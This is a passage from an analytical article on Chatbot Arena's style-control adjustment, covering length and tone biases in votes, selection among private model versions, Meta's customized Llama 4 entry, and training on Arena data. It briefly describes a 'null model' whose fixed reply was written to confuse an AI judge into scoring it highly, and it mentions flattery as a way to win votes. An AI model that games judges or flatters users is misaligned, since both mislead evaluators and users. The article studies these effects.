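| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

The coefficient for length is about eight times the next largest positive one. If each feature was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression controlled for tone. The coefficient for a very positive tone falls by about a third when the regression also includes length and formatting, which suggests that very positive answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

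Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the chatbots that insulted them.

Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking that controlled for sentiment, and Claude 3.7 rose. But sentiment control doesn't measure sycophancy. It classifies replies by tone, so a calm reply counts as neutral and a cheerful one as positive, whether they endorse a user's bad decision or correct it.

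### What Arena publishes in late 2026

Style control is now a routine part of the leaderboard. Arena's public dataset of past rankings, released in 2026, lists its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, because style affected votes on search answers differently. This suggests that the style-controlled ranking is the default for text, since search would otherwise not have needed an exception.

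In April 2025, LMArena promised to add sentiment control to every category soon, but its changelog, which begins in July 2025, has no entry about it through late October 2026.

Arena has also used the method for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left and the model from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, much as it had for length.

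### When the adjustment removes too much or too little

Li and colleagues warn that style control is observational. Answer length isn't randomly assigned, so the coefficient for length also reflects anything else that goes with length. In their example, a model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The regression may then attribute votes to length that were due to the reasoning.

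In the invented example, suppose that half of the 0.6 coefficient reflects a taste for length and half reflects useful content. The right adjustment would then be 0.10 instead of 0.20, and A's adjusted win rate would be about 58%. The leaderboard's figure of 55% would penalize A for being helpful. The regression can also underestimate how much voters like length itself. This happens if models ramble when they don't know the answer, because long answers then lose some votes for being wrong.

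Giving each model its own strength term in the regression helps with part of this problem. If one model is better and wordier than another in every conversation, the regression can attribute its wins to its strength. The length coefficient then depends mainly on whether a model does better when its answers are longer than usual relative to its opponent's. But those answers may also contain more information, so the coefficient may still partly reflect content.

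Loading time on Scale AI's leaderboard shows how a correction could remove real differences in quality. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, though probably not because they enjoyed waiting. Scale AI suggests that they associated a long wait with careful thinking, but adds that the regression may have left out some other cause. For example, slow models may reason more carefully and give better answers, in which case controlling for loading time removes some of the quality that a leaderboard should measure. When loading time was the only control, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second place to seventh.

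A randomized experiment could separate these effects. Arena could change the length of some answers while keeping their content, then randomly show voters either the original or the rewritten version. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials.

### Can developers still game an adjusted score?

Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or verbose and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The plain win rate ranged from 23% for the concise answers to 64% for the verbose ones, while the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. The correction therefore removed about three-quarters of the gap between concise and verbose answers. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the concise answers left out something useful.

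A length correction does not prevent other tricks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. They wrote the reply to confuse the AI judge, and the null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The attack exploits how a language model processes instructions, so it would not work on Arena's human voters.

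On Arena, the main dispute is about selection. Companies can test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and then release the one that voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. If every version's measured score includes some luck, the highest score will usually belong to a version that was lucky:

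$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat{s}_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{s}_k]$$

Here $\hat{s}_k$ is the measured score of version $k$ and $N$ is the number of versions. The inequality holds for both plain and adjusted scores, so style control does not remove the effect.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation but give two incompatible figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes arrive.

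Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Both sides can be right, because a company can exploit ordinary noise by picking the highest of several scores.

If a company tests 27 versions of a model on Arena and releases the one voters preferred, new votes will correct any part of its score that came from luck. But if voters preferred that version because it was the most flattering, its score may stay high. Style control would remove only the part of the score that comes from length and formatting.

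### Evidence that developers train for Arena

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that investors were using Arena scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Companies probably responded to that incentive.

Meta's response is the best-documented case. In April 2025, the model it entered on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the version of Llama 4 Maverick it released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

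Voters seem to have rated the two versions very differently. In a plain ranking of Arena votes from April to July 2025, published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the experimental version came ninth, within the margin of error of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Scale AI's plain ranking that September, the public version came last of 13 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth. The leaderboards have different voters and prompts, so the comparison cannot measure how much the customization helped. It also doesn't show how Meta customized the model or whether Meta changed the preference data.

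Arena had offered style control for more than seven months when Meta entered the experimental Maverick, but this had not stopped Meta from building it. The model fell on the leaderboard when Arena adjusted for style and tone together, so some of its appeal came from features that the corrections could detect.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. They fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. They kept the rest of the training the same and did not tune the settings. They then used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

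| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report that the win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. They consider this gain a conservative estimate, since large companies have much more Arena data than the researchers did.

LMArena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so it does not support a claim about scores on Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that correlation is among existing models and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts, just as a reward model's good score may not hold once a model is trained against it.

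The experiment still shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's performance on Arena-like prompts, as scored by an AI judge. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from style. The model could have learned to write longer or better-formatted answers that the judge scores higher, or become better at the sorts of questions people ask on Arena. Familiarity with those questions would help, because some of them repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Arena uses a filter to limit the influence of the most common prompts. After Arena strengthened it in July 2025, the filter removed about 10% of votes from the leaderboard's calculations.

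### The votes themselves stay uncorrected

Arena itself provides data to developers. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. It also publishes some of its votes. A July 2025 release contains 140,000 conversations, with the winner of each comparison and counts of tokens and formatting elements.

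Style control changes only how Arena calculates the ranking, so these winners stay the same. In the invented example, a developer who downloads A's comparisons with B will still find the 800-token answer marked as the winner 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those pairs can learn to favor length, just as it could before August 2024. Policy training can then turn the 60–40 split into a model that gives long answers almost every time, as in the earlier example.

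A leaderboard can correct its ranking for length and still supply training data that favor longer responses. A developer could use the counts in the public dataset to balance the pairs, but that would be a separate decision, and unlike the ranking correction, it would fix the preference data.

### What an adjusted score rewards

Even a developer who cares only about the adjusted ranking may have no reason to write shorter answers. Suppose that making a model's answers longer changes its log-odds of winning by $g z$, where $z$ is the change in the normalized length difference. Style control subtracts $\gamma z$, so the adjusted log-odds change by

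$$(g - \gamma)\,z$$

as long as one model's votes are too few to alter the coefficient $\gamma$. If the extra length appeals to voters about as much as extra length usually does, $g$ equals $\gamma$ and the adjusted score stays the same. If the extra text contains useful detail, $g$ is larger and the score rises. It falls if the text is padding that voters find duller than usual.

In the invented example, cutting A's answers from 800 tokens to 400 would lower its plain win rate from 60% to 55% if $g$ equals $\gamma$. Its adjusted win rate would stay at 55%. So at best, style control removes a reason to pad answers. A company would need some other reason to shorten them, such as the cost of generating tokens.

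The adjusted score could have a more direct effect when a company uses it to choose between finished versions. Suppose the company has a second version of A, which writes 400-token answers and wins 57% of votes against B. The first version has the higher plain score, 60% to 57%, but the second has the higher adjusted score, 57% to 55%. If the company chose by the adjusted score, users would get a model that writes shorter answers, even though nobody had changed how either version was trained.

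The four features that style control adjusts for don't include flattery or confident tone, so these can still raise a model's score in full unless they correlate with length or formatting. A company that stopped padding its answers because of style control could use flattery and a confident tone to win votes instead.

### What has happened to answers since 2024

Scale AI's figures from September 2025 suggest that style control did not strongly discourage long answers. More than a year after Arena introduced it, the Gemini models were still the wordiest of those tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Scale AI's uncorrected ranking partly because its answers were long. It had also led the uncorrected ranking of Arena votes that summer. These figures are a single snapshot, though, and Google's answers might have been even longer without style control.

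Changes in voters' tastes also can't show whether the models changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) found that the style coefficients, which measure how strongly votes depend on a difference in style between two answers, had been fairly stable over time. But they would stay the same if every model's answers doubled or halved in length.

A change in style can also look like a response to a leaderboard when it isn't one. On March 27, 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o and listed "Fewer emojis" among the improvements. Willison noted at the time that the new version took second place on Arena. Arena began counting emoji in April, so sentiment control cannot have prompted the update, and the original style control did not cover emoji. Complaints from users are a simpler explanation. If OpenAI had made the same change two months later, it would have been easy to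 credit the leaderboard.

Arena's public datasets could support a better test. They record which model wrote each answer and how long it was, so a researcher could compare each company's answers to similar prompts before and after August 2024. The prompts need to be similar because people's questions have changed. The share of prompts not in English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Even a clear drop in length could have several causes, including efforts to cut running costs, complaints about padding and better preference data. An internal record showing that a company rejected a wordy version of a model because of its adjusted score would be far stronger evidence.

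Developers' stated reasons for changing training don't always involve the leaderboard. The Olmo 3 team, for example, filtered its preference pairs by length because it had found a bias in the data, and it kept the filter because the shorter answers seemed more usable.

The corrections have had a clearer influence on research. Many of the experiments with length fixes described earlier report length-controlled win rates, and whether a fix looks worthwhile can depend on the measure used. The RRM method, for example, raised the DPO policy's plain win rate by only 2 points but its length-controlled win rate by 19. Interest in such fixes predates the adjusted scores, though. Singhal and colleagues were already balancing preference pairs by length in 2023, before either leaderboard had made its correction.
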